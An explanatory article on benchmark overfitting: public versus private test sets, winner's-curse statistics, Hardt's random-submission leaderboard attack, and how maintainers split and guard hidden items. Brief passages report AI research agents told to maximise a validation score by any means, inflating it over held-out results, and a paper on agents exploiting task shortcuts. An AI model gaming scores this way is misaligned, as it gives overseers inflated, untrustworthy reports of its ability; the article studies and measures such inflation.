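# Private leaderboards and held-out scores for detecting overfitting to public benchmarks

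## How public benchmarks, private test sets and leaderboards work

A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. Models are scored on a part of the collection called the test set, and each question or task in it is an item. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of items a model gets right. A leaderboard lists models in order of score. One organisation, the maintainer, usually holds the items, runs the scoring and publishes the list, while developers (companies, university groups, hobbyists) build the models and submit them.

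A benchmark's items stay the same from one submission to the next, so a developer who submits often can learn what raises the score without making the model any better at the work the benchmark is meant to represent. Maintainers therefore keep some items unpublished, and these form the private set, also called the held-out set or hidden set. The public set is the items that the maintainer has published, or on which developers see their score after each submission. The public-private gap is a model's public score minus its private score. A large gap is a reason to suspect that the public score is too high, though an uneven split of easy and hard items can also produce one.

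Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, traces the method of splitting data into a training set and a test set to the late 1950s in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Model builders could use the training set however they liked, and they competed on the test set. Statistical theory required the test set to stay locked away, but researchers put test sets on the internet, where the popular ones have been downloaded millions of times.

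### Why rank matters to developers

Benchmark results have influenced AI funding for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 speech-transcription benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, on which the best AI systems did no better than plain statistical methods. The result helped dry up funding for the field. In 2012 a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, and set off the deep learning boom.

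Chief executives have quoted to shareholders their company's result on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all published scores on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract grid puzzles, in the documents accompanying their 2025 models. The researchers also relay the common complaint that companies have a marketing reason to train for the test. Their own 2025 competition offered $25,000 for the top score and drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, about ten per team.

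Researchers care about rank because the order of models often carries over from one dataset to another, while accuracies rarely do, even when the datasets are similar. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, but warns that they are less dependable for language models, whose training data outsiders cannot inspect.

### What chance does to a score

NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the specific items in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. People choosing a model from a leaderboard mostly want to know its generalized accuracy, which they can only estimate from a limited number of items.

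A hypothetical leaderboard has 1,000 public items and 400 private items. Forty developers each submit one model a month, for a total of 480 submissions a year, and immediately see its score on the public items. If the maintainer drew both sets at random from one large pool of questions, a model that would answer 80 percent of the pool correctly will usually score slightly above or below 80 percent on each set, because the draw may include a larger or smaller share of the questions it can answer.

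The standard error is the typical size of that miss. An item that a model gets right with probability p, and that counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, has variance p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent items divides the variance by n, and taking the square root gives

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

For a model with a true accuracy of 80 percent, the standard error on the 400 private items is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or two percentage points. On the 1,000 public items it is about 1.3 points. Roughly 95 in 100 scores fall within two standard errors of the true value, so the model could score anywhere between 76 and 84 percent on the private set by chance alone. A one-point lead on that set is a difference of four questions.

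The formula assumes that questions are independent, but often they are not. A benchmark may include several questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage will miss them all. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions beside every score, shows that accounting for such clusters can more than triple the standard error, so an error of two points could become six or more.

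Ranks are even less stable when many models have nearly the same score. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues point out in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) that chance alone can then produce large differences between public and private rankings, even though each score changes only slightly.

### Three causes of inflated scores

Chance pushes scores up as often as down. Inflation is a push in one direction, and it has three main causes.

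Adaptive overfitting is score inflation that comes from using earlier scores on a test set to choose or change later submissions. A test score is a fair estimate of a model's ability only while the model does not depend on the test set, and choosing by score creates that dependence. Suppose a developer on the invented leaderboard has two versions of equal ability, which score 79 and 81 percent on the public items, and keeps the higher-scoring one. Its extra points come from luck with those 1,000 questions, and that luck does not carry over to the 400 private ones. This can happen even if nobody has read the questions. If the maintainer has published the items with their answers, developers can also score any number of versions on their own machines, so the record of official submissions will understate how much selection has taken place.

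Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It doesn't depend on feedback from earlier submissions, so it can distort even a developer's first score. It can also happen by accident, because language models train on large crawls of the web. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on AI agents that exploit shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, lists several sources of contamination: the test items themselves, paraphrases that exact-match filters miss, and other datasets built from the benchmark.

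Distribution tuning means training on data chosen to resemble a benchmark, without using its items. For example, a developer might add thousands of multiple-choice questions to the training data because the important benchmarks are multiple-choice. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) calls this "training on the test task" and treats it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. The paper compared 56 language models and found that, for the same amount of training computation, those trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. After every model received the same extra training on tasks similar to the benchmarks, the newer models' advantage disappeared, and the models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking.

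To test whether contamination explained the original lead, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues turned to two other benchmarks, on which newer models had no advantage. When they rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, newer models had a large advantage. The underlying questions were the same both times, so practice with the format explains the advantage much better than memorisation does.

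Whether such practice makes a score misleading depends on how the score is used. The improvement is real for a buyer who needs a model to answer multiple-choice questions, but the score misleads a reader who takes MMLU as a measure of knowledge.

A private set exposes these causes unequally.

| Cause | Public score | Private score | Does the gap reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive overfitting to public scores | Rises | Little or no change | Yes, if the rise exceeds chance error |
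| Contamination with public items | Rises | Little or no change, unless private items have leaked too | Yes, on the same condition |
| Distribution tuning | Rises | Rises about as much, if the private items resemble the public ones | No |

Contamination and adaptive overfitting can both raise a model's public score above its private score, so the gap alone doesn't show which one occurred. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions with a released validation split and an unpublished test split, concludes that a model whose validation score is far higher than its test score has "seen the validation split". That is the most likely explanation for a very large gap, but a developer who only used the released questions to pick the best of many versions, without training on them, would also get a higher validation score.

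Distribution tuning is harder to detect, because a private set can miss it even when the set stays secret. The maintainers of ARC-AGI believe this happened to the first two versions of their benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a loop in which a model generates new puzzles in the style of the public ones, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the successful reasoning, potentially over millions of puzzles. If the private puzzles resemble the public ones, this training prepares the model for them too. As evidence, the maintainers cite Google's Gemini 3, which used the benchmark's number code for colours in its reasoning although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. This strongly suggests that the model had trained on ARC data, but it is little indication of how much the training raised its score, and Chollet and colleagues concede that they cannot quantify the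 effect.

To address this, the maintainers made the private tasks in the third version deliberately unlike the public ones. An early trial showed how much resemblance matters. Researchers wrote custom software around a model with three of the public tasks in mind, and the maintainers then tested it on others. With one of these programs, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one task but stayed at 0 on another task. The private tasks are also harder by design, so every model should score lower on them, and a raw gap between public and private scores no longer indicates overfitting.

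### Three arrangements called a private leaderboard

A private leaderboard is a ranking computed on the private set. Maintainers use the term for three arrangements that differ in who sees the private scores and when.

Kaggle, the largest platform for machine-learning competitions, reveals private scores once, at the end of a competition. The organisers randomly divide the test items into a public and a private part and release them all without answers, shuffled together, so that competitors should not know which part an item belongs to. Competitors submit predictions for the whole set. As Roelofs and colleagues describe, the server scores every submission on both parts but updates the leaderboard with the public score only. Before the deadline, each competitor chooses a few submissions for the final evaluation, usually two according to a Kaggle handbook from Packt. The private scores of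 these submissions decide the winner. The proportions of public and private items vary widely. One image-recognition contest had 300 public items and 9,700 private ones, and a contest on predicting votes had 696 of each.

A misleading public score does harm when competitors use it to choose their final submissions. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports one competitor's results, in which the model with the best public score, 0.856, scored only 0.832 on the private part, while another entry with a middling public score reached 0.860. Anyone choosing by the public leaderboard would have discarded the better model. The competitor blames overfitting to the public part, which is plausible, but a 2.4-point drop could also be chance if the parts were small.

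Kaggle's format protects the private set by hiding private scores until the contest closes, so competitors can't adjust their entries in response to them. This protection ends once the scores are revealed. If an organiser reused the same private items in a second contest, entrants would start with the full table of results from the first.

Other maintainers keep the items hidden but publish the scores continuously. In NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (NIST, 2026), developers submit models, NIST tests them on data that it does not release, and a public leaderboard shows the results with measures of uncertainty. ARC Prize used a "semi-private" set for the running leaderboard of its 2025 competition and a separate, fully private set for the final scores. Hiding the items is a good defence against contamination, but it does much less against adaptive overfitting because the published scores still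 give developers feedback. They can change a model, look at the new score, and keep the change if the score went up, just as they could with a public set.

Feedback from repeated submissions can reveal a lot about a private test set. By 2024 the ARC organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). With only 100 tasks, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of five points, so choosing the highest of many scores can easily mean choosing a lucky one. Deliberately exploiting the feedback takes many submissions. The simulated attackers in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) inflated their results using only restricted leaderboard feedback, but each had at least 2,048 submissions, compared with twelve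 a year for a developer on the invented leaderboard.

In the remaining arrangement, only the maintainer sees the private scores and uses them to check the public ones. The evaluators of TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting sabotaged AI models, compared teams' scores on a test set with their scores on a separate holdout set. They reasoned that a team extracting information about the test set through repeated submissions would do much better on it than on the holdout. Their *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) found no significant difference of that kind in the cases examined. However, the trends were hard to interpret because several sub-teams of unequal strength submitted under one name, and teams that had already met the target went on to try riskier methods.

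On the hypothetical leaderboard, continuous publication would give developers 480 private scores each year. A single release in December would give them none in time to influence that year's submissions, and a maintainer who kept the scores secret would give them none at all. Acting on secret scores still reveals some information, because a developer whose model is removed from the ranking learns that its private score was poor. Developers must also trust the maintainer that the hidden items are sound and the scoring is correct. As a partial solution, NIST recommends sharing data on a representative subset of tasks so that outsiders can look for faults while the held-out items stay hidden.

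## How repeated submissions inflate a score

A developer who submits several models and reports only the best result can get an inflated score without learning anything about the test set. Suppose 20 models would each answer 70 percent of a large pool of questions correctly, and a maintainer scores them all on 500 questions drawn from the pool. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or 2.05 percentage points, so some models will score about 68 percent and others about 72. The average of the 20 scores is still a fair estimate of the models' accuracy on the pool, but the highest score is too high on average because the developer chose it after seeing the results.

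With a few hundred items, the scores scatter around the true accuracy in roughly the shape of a normal distribution. The best of k scores then exceeds the true accuracy, on average, by

expected inflation = SE × κ(k),

where κ(k) is the average value of the largest of k independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give values of about 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen. For 20 draws κ is 1.87, and the inflation in the example is 3.8 points. For 100 draws it is 2.51, and the inflation is 5.1 points, so a developer with 100 equally good models would report about 75 percent for a model whose true accuracy is 70.

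On the hypothetical leaderboard with 1,000 public items, a developer who submits twelve equally good models with a true accuracy of 80 percent can expect the best public score to be about 2.1 points too high. Each extra submission adds less inflation than the one before, and going from 100 models to 1,000 adds only another 1.5 points. Adding items reduces the inflation slowly, since a maintainer needs four times as many to halve it.

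The private score of the chosen model does not have this bias, because the developer did not use the private items to choose it. The bias returns if the maintainer ranks models by private score and reports the winner's score as its accuracy. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen et al., 2026) points out that this "winner's curse" comes from chance error in the scores, so keeping the items secret does not remove it.

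### Models that make the same mistakes

The formula assumes that each model's luck is independent of the others'. In practice much of it is shared. If the 500 questions happen to include many that every model finds easy, all the scores go up together, and picking the highest gains nothing from that. Selection can exploit only the luck that differs between models, which depends on how often one of them is right where another is wrong. If any two models differ in this way on a share d of the items, and they are equally accurate, the formula becomes

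expected inflation = κ(k) × √( d / 2n ).

For independent models at 70 percent accuracy, d is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, which gives the same 3.8 and 5.1 points as before.

Real models differ less than that. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of images. If they had made their mistakes independently, the figure would have been 62 percent. All 66 models were right on the same 27.8 percent of images and wrong on another 4.7 percent. With 85 percent agreement in the example above, d is 0.15, and the expected inflation falls from 3.8 to 2.3 points for 20 models and from 5.1 to 3.1 points for 100.

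Differences in ability reduce the inflation further, since a clearly weaker model rarely wins by luck. Both effects show up on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-engineering tasks. In early 2026 its leaderboard had 173 entries, with two tied at the top on 79.2 percent. If all 173 had been equally good and independent, the simple formula would put the winner's inflation at nearly five points. Xu and colleagues estimated it at 0.9 points. They repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks, ranked the entries on each sample, measured how much higher the winner scored on the sample than on all 500 tasks, and rescaled the result to the full benchmark. A simulation fitted to the same benchmark, with known true accuracies, gave an average of 1.4 points.

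Inflation of 0.9 points is enough to make it hard to tell whether a new top score reflects real progress. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than that. Across 14 benchmarks, estimates of the inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the two largest came from test sets of only 50 tasks.

These estimates cover only the effect of luck when choosing among entries on the leaderboard. If a developer scores 30 versions privately and submits the best, that choice inflates the score further, and readers can't see this from the list of entries. Companies have privately tested variants and submitted the best on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes.

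### Keeping whatever scores higher

Developers tend to make one change at a time, keeping it if the score goes up and starting the next change from there, rather than build a batch of models and choose once. Hu and Tang studied this routine with small language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, and the program scored them on a fixed set of items and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang also tested the results on 600 items not used to choose rewrites.

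In the main experiment, which was planned in writing beforehand, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the 600 items when the program chose on 16 items, depending on the task and model. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. In a smaller follow-up, a newer model started from instructions that were already good. When the program chose on 16 items, the reported gain on a question-classification task averaged 12.5 points over four runs, while accuracy on the 600 items fell by 2.2 points.

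A harmful change can survive because the rule depends only on the measured effect. A change that makes the model worse by exactly one standard error of the comparison will still look like an improvement about 16 percent of the time. When it does, its measured effect is on average 1.53 standard errors too high, so the loss appears as a gain of about half a standard error. Such errors had many chances to occur in the experiments, because after the first round only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites were real improvements.

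However, a lucky version makes further inflation harder, because the next version has to beat a score that is already too high. With 16 items, rewrites that replaced a previously selected version overstated their gain by 5.2 points on average, whereas the researchers' model predicted 9.7 points for a fresh set of items. The smaller overstatement fits this explanation, but the study did not isolate the cause.

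### Extracting hidden labels from random guesses

The keep-if-better routine uses each score only once. A developer can inflate the result much further by combining the information in many scores, even if the submissions use no knowledge of the task. Hardt showed this in 2015 with a procedure that *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) analyses formally.

In a hypothetical competition, competitors answer 12,000 yes-or-no questions whose correct answers, the labels, are hidden. The public leaderboard uses 4,000 of the questions, and competitors do not know which. One competitor answers every question by tossing a coin, submits the list and notes the public score, then repeats this hundreds of times with new tosses. The competitor discards every list that scored below 50 percent. For the final submission, the competitor answers each question with the answer that most of the remaining lists gave.

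Each list has an expected score of 50 percent, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 4,000), or 0.79 points. The lists that score above 50 percent average about 50.6 percent, so a kept list matches about 25 more of the 4,000 scored labels than a typical random list. The competitor doesn't know which 25, but each scored answer on a kept list has about a 0.506 probability of being right, instead of 0.5.

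A single vote with a 0.506 probability of being right is barely better than a coin flip. But with 400 submissions, the competitor keeps about 200 lists, and an average of 101.3 of them have the right answer to each scored question, with a standard deviation of about 7. That average is 1.3 votes, or 0.18 standard deviations, above the 100 that would make a tie, so the majority vote is right on about 57 percent of the scored questions.

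The same arithmetic works for any number of submissions. The average margin of the right answer grows in proportion to the number of kept lists, k/2, while the random variation in the vote grows only with its square root. The advantage on each list is proportional to 1/√n. Putting these together, and as long as k is well below n, the final score is about

0.5 + 0.23 × √( k / n ).

Blum and Hardt prove that the inflation is at least of this order, √(k/n). The public score does not depend on the other 8,000 questions, so choosing lists by public score leaves the answers to those questions random, and the final submission gets about 50 percent of them right. In a simulation with these set sizes, the public score kept rising with the number of submissions while the score on the remaining questions stayed where it began.

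The formulas show how much the voting step adds to simple selection when 4,000 labels count towards the public score.

| Random submissions | Public score of the best single list | Public score of the majority vote | Expected score on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 57.1% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 52.7% | 63.9% | 50% |

Only the last submission in this procedure depends on earlier scores. The competitor could have written all the coin-toss lists on the first day. Using those scores once is enough to raise the inflation from 2.3 points to 7.1.

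### From random lists to a real leaderboard

A competitor who starts from pure guesswork would stay near the bottom of most leaderboards, even with seven extra points. Hardt therefore extended the method to start from two existing solutions. For each question, a new submission takes its answer from one of the two at random. The competitor keeps the submissions that score above the average of the two original scores, and a vote among them decides which original's answer to use for each question.

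Hardt applied this to the Heritage Health Prize, a Kaggle competition that ran for two years with a prize pool of $3 million. The calculation suggests that a competitor could have improved a public score from 0.4623 (146th place) to 0.4519 (6th place) within about 700 submissions, where lower scores were better. That number was realistic, since one team made 671. The method needed no information about the patients and made no progress on the medical prediction problem. It would not have won the prize, because Kaggle chose the winner using separate data.

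The result is a model of what might have happened, because Hardt did not have the competition's real answers and had to construct plausible ones from published information. The notebook for the calculation, *The Leaderboard Problem*, lists what was available: 70,943 test cases, an assumed 30 percent of them used for the public score, the scoring formula, and the scores of two trivial submissions, one predicting zero for everyone and the other predicting the best single constant. Different assumptions about the hidden answers would give different ranks, and Hardt warned against treating the figures as definitive. A more dependable finding is that the scores were crowded together. A change of about 0.01 in the score corresponded to a difference of 140 places, so a modest bias could rearrange much of the leaderboard.

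The same idea works on language-model benchmarks. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* simulated attacks with thousands of submissions each. Every submission was a random rule that sent each question to one of two existing models, and the final entry was a majority vote among the successful rules. Even when the leaderboard revealed only new record scores, the final entry took first place on the reused questions, but not on held-out ones, in 48.5 percent of trials on average. The rate ranged from 0.8 percent on one benchmark to 76 percent on another. When the leaderboard also showed results for each task, the average rose to 95.2 percent. The final entry did not come first on the held-out questions in any trial.

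### Why an ordinary confidence interval fails

The majority vote of 400 random submissions scores 57.1 percent on 4,000 items. The usual 95 percent confidence interval, two standard errors on either side, runs from 55.5 to 58.7 percent, which excludes the true accuracy of 50 percent. A reader who sees only the final score and the number of items cannot detect the problem, because the interval would be correct for a model fixed before anyone looked at the test set.

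If the model is fixed before the maintainer draws the test items at random, about 95 of every 100 possible test sets will produce a 95% confidence interval that contains the model's true accuracy. With feedback from earlier submissions, the developer instead adapts the model to the peculiarities of a test set that is already fixed. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) identifies this lack of independence between model and test data as the reason that classical confidence bounds no longer hold.

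Statisticians knew about this problem long before leaderboards existed. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) illustrates it with Freedman's paradox, in which an analyst uses the data to select promising variables and then runs a standard significance test on the same data. The test doesn't account for the selection or for the other analyses the analyst could have chosen.

A correction for multiple submissions does exist, but it works only if the developer fixes them all in advance. For k such models, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on chance errors, gives

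P(at least one score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n).

The factor k appears because the bound adds up each model's chance of a large error. With 400 models and 4,000 items, the probability that every score lies within 3.5 points of its true value is at least 95 percent. The majority vote is only the 401st submission, but its score is off by 7.1 points, twice the supposed limit.

The bound fails because the developer did not fix that last submission in advance. Its contents depend on which of the 400 lists scored well. Each list could have been kept or discarded, so there were 2⁴⁰⁰ possible final votes, and the bound has to cover all of them. Replacing k with 2⁴⁰⁰ makes the bound valid but widens it from 3.5 points to almost 19, which is too wide to be of much use.

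This also explains why error can grow faster with feedback. When the developer fixes all k models beforehand, the largest likely error is of order √(log k / n). With feedback, the number of possible submissions can grow exponentially with k. The logarithm of that number then grows in proportion to k, so the error can reach the order of √(k/n). Mania and colleagues count the possible submissions for a general strategy. A test set of n items can return n + 1 different scores, so if the developer responds to each exact score, the submission in round k could be any of as many as (n + 1)^(k−1) models, depending on the earlier scores.

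Scores become unreliable after far fewer submissions when people use earlier scores to design later submissions. Mania and colleagues calculate that if nobody used the scores to design models, and each model had a true accuracy of about 76 percent, a maintainer could score 257,397 models on 50,000 images, the size of ImageNet's validation set, and still have 95 percent confidence that every score was within one point of the truth. On a yes-or-no test of the same size, a majority vote over roughly 100 random submissions is enough to create a one-point error. To keep the error constant, the maintainer needs to enlarge the test set in proportion to the logarithm of the number of submissions in the first case, and in proportion to the number itself in the second.

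A developer can achieve the √(k/n) rate with sufficiently precise scores and a strategy designed to exploit them. Maintainers can lower this rate by releasing less information. For example, Blum and Hardt's Ladder rule reveals a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best.

### Inflation without an intention to cheat

The steps of Hardt's procedure are close to normal practice, although teams acting in good faith submit real models rather than random guesses. A team trains many models, drops those that do poorly on the leaderboard, and averages the predictions of the rest. Averaging several models, known as ensembling, is a standard and legitimate way to improve accuracy. Mania and colleagues note that the strategy behind the √(k/n) bias resembles this practice. The combined entry is often better than the individual models, so its higher public score can reflect both real improvement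 and inflation, and the team cannot separate the two without fresh data.

Automated tools can make the same mistake even when no human does the choosing. Hu and Tang tested GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a language model's prompt and returns the version with the best validation score. With 16 validation items, GEPA reported a 38.8-point improvement on question classification when the real improvement was 19.2 points. On GSM8K it reported a gain of 6.2 points for a prompt that was actually 0.9 points worse, so a developer who relied on these figures would have unknowingly overstated the results.

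Ordinary development doesn't have to extract much information from a test set, though. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let AI research agents search for good models using repeated validation scores, then condensed each agent's strategy into a note of at most 32 tokens, or about two dozen words. A fresh agent with the note and the training data, but no access to the validation set, largely matched the original performance. A note this short can hold choices such as the model's size or learning method, but very little about the answers to particular validation items. Hardt's majority vote, by contrast, depends on a record of hundreds of decisions to keep or discard a list.

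When the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. The advantage disappeared when a fresh agent had to work from a short note.

Bertran and colleagues found little inflation in ordinary search and Hu and Tang found a great deal, but their test sets differed greatly in size. The agents' classification tasks had at least 5,000 validation items, while the worst of the instruction-rewriting results came from 16. At 70 percent accuracy, the standard error is 0.6 points on 5,000 items and 11.5 points on 16, so repeatedly keeping whatever scores higher can inflate the score by chance far more on the smaller set.

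## Building and guarding a private test set

A gap between public and private scores points to overfitting only if nothing else makes the scores differ. A maintainer therefore has to build the two sets so that a model that hasn't overfit to the public set does about equally well on both, and then test developers' models on the private set without revealing its contents to them.

### Dividing one pool of items

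The most reliable way to get similar public and private sets is to write all the items first and then divide them at random. If a maintainer publishes a benchmark and writes the private items a year later, the new items may be harder, in which case even models that haven't overfitted will score lower on them. A random division spreads the hard items across both sets. Chance can still put more of them in one set, but the maintainer can calculate how large that imbalance is likely to be.

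MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that runs AI benchmarks, divided a single pool in this way for its safety benchmark, AILuminate. The benchmark measures how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer to prompts that try to elicit one, such as requests for help with a violent crime. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and MLCommons then split them into a practice test and an official test. Each has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 kinds of hazard, as Ghosh, Luger and colleagues report in *AILUMINATE* (2025). MLCommons publishes a tenth of the practice prompts, gives out the rest on request and keeps the official prompts confidential.

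A purely random draw can leave a small category with too few items, so some maintainers draw separately within each category. The Thai legal benchmark *NitiBench+* has 1,670 items from the decisions of three courts, covering 17 areas of law with 56 to 146 items each. For the private test split, its maintainers drew 29 or 30 items from every area, 500 in all. Within each area, they also preserved the proportions of cases whose law parliament has amended, repealed or left unchanged since the decision. They then drew 498 more items the same way and published them as the validation split. The remaining 672 items are the reserve.

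Near-duplicates need separate treatment. Two court decisions can raise the same legal question, and if one is in the public set and the other in the private set, a developer who trains on the public item has in effect trained on the private one too. Both scores then rise, so the gap between them doesn't reveal the contamination. NitiBench+ grouped decisions that share a question, took at most one from each group for the test split, and kept the others in that group out of the validation split. AILuminate may be more exposed to this problem because MLCommons let its suppliers write some prompts as variants of a common original, and a simple random split could put variants of the same original in both sets.

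Some benchmarks, like the third version of ARC-AGI, have public and private sets that differ on purpose. *BatchBench* (Topf, Sanchez-Fernandez and Klambauer, 2026) tests whether a model can tell from a microscope image which of 2,000 chemical compounds the cells received. Nine laboratories supplied the public images and four others supplied the private ones, because the benchmark measures how well models handle images from unfamiliar laboratories. The mix of compounds also differs, with images of eight easily recognised compounds making up 51 percent of the public set but only 36 percent of the private set. As with ARC-AGI's third version, a lower private score is therefore not a sign of overfitting.

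### Checking that the sets are equally hard

After dividing the items into public and private sets, a maintainer can check the split by scoring many models on both before publishing either. No developer has had a chance to overfit yet, so any consistent gap in scores comes from the items themselves.

The NitiBench+ maintainers had 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answer every item three times. The models worked in three settings: from memory, with a search tool, and with the relevant sections of law in the prompt. Each answer earns 0 to 10 points under the Thai bar examination's marking scheme. A model's scores on the two splits differed by 0.05 points on average and by 0.16 at most. The rank correlation between the splits, which is 1 when both put the models in the same order, was between 0.97 and 0.99.

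The correlation is less impressive than the small differences in score, because the 13 models' test scores with the search tool ranged from 0.87 to 4.93, and most were too far apart for a slight imbalance in difficulty to change their order. In that setting, 11 of the 13 models scored higher on the published split, and the average difference across all 13 was 0.04 points. A maintainer can allow for such a difference when judging a new model's gap between the splits.

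A more serious limitation is that all 13 models are fairly weak. None reached 6 points in any setting, while the best commercial models on the leaderboard score between 7.5 and 8. Two sets can be equally hard for weak models but not for strong ones, since a question that every weak model fails cannot affect how they compare but may separate the leaders. The results show a faint sign of this. When the maintainers supplied the law, the three strongest of the 13 models scored 0.08 to 0.11 points lower on the published split, while the weakest scored 0.10 higher. Differences this small could be chance. Running the commercial models on the validation split before publishing it would have shown whether the two splits are equally hard for strong models, but it would have required a second round of tests.

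### How many items to hide and how many to hold back

The formula for the standard error also gives the number of private items a maintainer needs. Solving it for n gives

n = p(1 − p) / SE².

Reducing the standard error for a model with 80 percent accuracy from the hypothetical leaderboard's two percentage points to one takes 1,600 private items, and reducing it to half a point takes 6,400. The gap between public and private scores includes the chance error of both, so a small private set limits how precisely the gap can be measured, however large the public set is.

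Benchmarks that count rare events need more items. To earn AILuminate's top grade, a chatbot may give harmful answers to at most 0.1 percent of the prompts, or 12 of the 12,000 in the full official test. A chatbot whose true rate is twice that limit would pass by luck less than 1 percent of the time. MLCommons also grades each hazard separately, and there the limit is one harmful answer out of 1,000. A chatbot with twice the permitted rate would pass that test about 41 percent of the time. More prompts would reduce this sampling error but not errors in marking, and Ghosh and colleagues consider mistakes by the automatic evaluator the largest source of uncertainty in AILuminate's grades.

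But cost favors a smaller test set, especially when a model searches or reasons at length. At list prices, Claude Fable 5.2 costs $1.74 per NitiBench+ item when it uses the search tool. One pass over the 500 private items costs about $870, whereas three passes over all 1,670 would cost about $8,700. The maintainers chose a smaller test split so they could afford to add new models as they appear. As a result, the leaderboard's scores for individual areas of law are each based on only 29 or 30 cases.

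A maintainer also needs private items that stay out of the regular test. The NitiBench+ reserve is meant to replace the test split if that split leaks. AILuminate's maintainers can use theirs earlier, by moving some reserve prompts into the official test and comparing results on new and old prompts. If a chatbot does much better on the old ones, its developer has probably adapted it to them, although the maintainers must first establish that the new prompts are no harder.

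The NitiBench+ reserve is large in total but unevenly spread across areas. The smallest area, securities and finance, had 56 items, and the test split took 29 or 30 of them, leaving at most 27 for the validation split and the reserve together. In at least eight of the 17 areas, the reserve is too small to supply another 29 items. If the test split leaked, the maintainers would have to write new questions for those areas or accept a replacement with a different mix of areas. Dividing each area into three equal parts would have avoided this, but it would have limited the test split to 18 or 19 items in the smallest area.

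### Three ways to run a hidden test

A private test set is useful only if someone runs models on it, and every way of doing so exposes something to either the test's owner or the model's developer.

| Arrangement | What the developer can see | What the maintainer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Developers upload predictions | The questions, but not the answers | The predictions only |
| Developers hand over code or weights | The scores only, if the program cannot send data out | The model |
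| The maintainer queries the developer's API | Every question, as it arrives | The model's answers only |

Kaggle competitions commonly release the test questions without the answers and have competitors submit their predictions. The organiser needs little computing power, and competitors can keep their models secret. However, competitors can read the questions and work out answers by hand, and the organiser cannot easily tell from a list of predictions whether a model produced them.

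To enter BatchBench, a developer submits a public code repository with instructions for building a self-contained program, which the maintainers' server runs on the private images. Outsiders can read the training code, and the developer receives only the scores. Secrecy does not fully protect this private set, because its images come from a large collection that anyone can download. Topf and colleagues therefore rely on a rule that forbids training on images from the four private laboratories, including indirectly by using a pretrained model that was trained on them.

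Companies that sell access to their models rarely share the weights. They offer an API, an online service that receives text or images and returns the model's output while the model stays on their servers. To test Claude Opus 5.5, BatchBench made an exception to its procedure and sent all 46,150 private images through an API, ten at a time. The model identified 41 correctly, close to what guessing would produce, but the images had left the maintainers' server.

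### API logging and the first-exposure rule

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues contrast testing a model through an API with school examinations. People who sit an exam remember only some of the questions, so little leaks out. An API provider receives the complete text of every question and can store it, and it may later end up in training data. The provider does not receive the answer key, but it could hire experts or use a stronger model to write answers.

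Thirteen of the 33 models on the NitiBench+ leaderboard run only on their providers' servers, so five companies have received the 500 private questions. In one setting, the prompt also contains the sections of law that the court relied on, which are a substantial part of the answer. Commercial models also helped build the benchmark. Claude models selected the court decisions and extracted the questions and answers, and a panel of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI graded the results. The reserve items went through the same process, so if a provider kept and trained on such text, the reserve could be compromised along with the test split. Nothing in the published results suggests that any provider did so, but the maintainers rely on the providers' conduct, as well as their own secrecy, to prevent anyone from training on the test questions.

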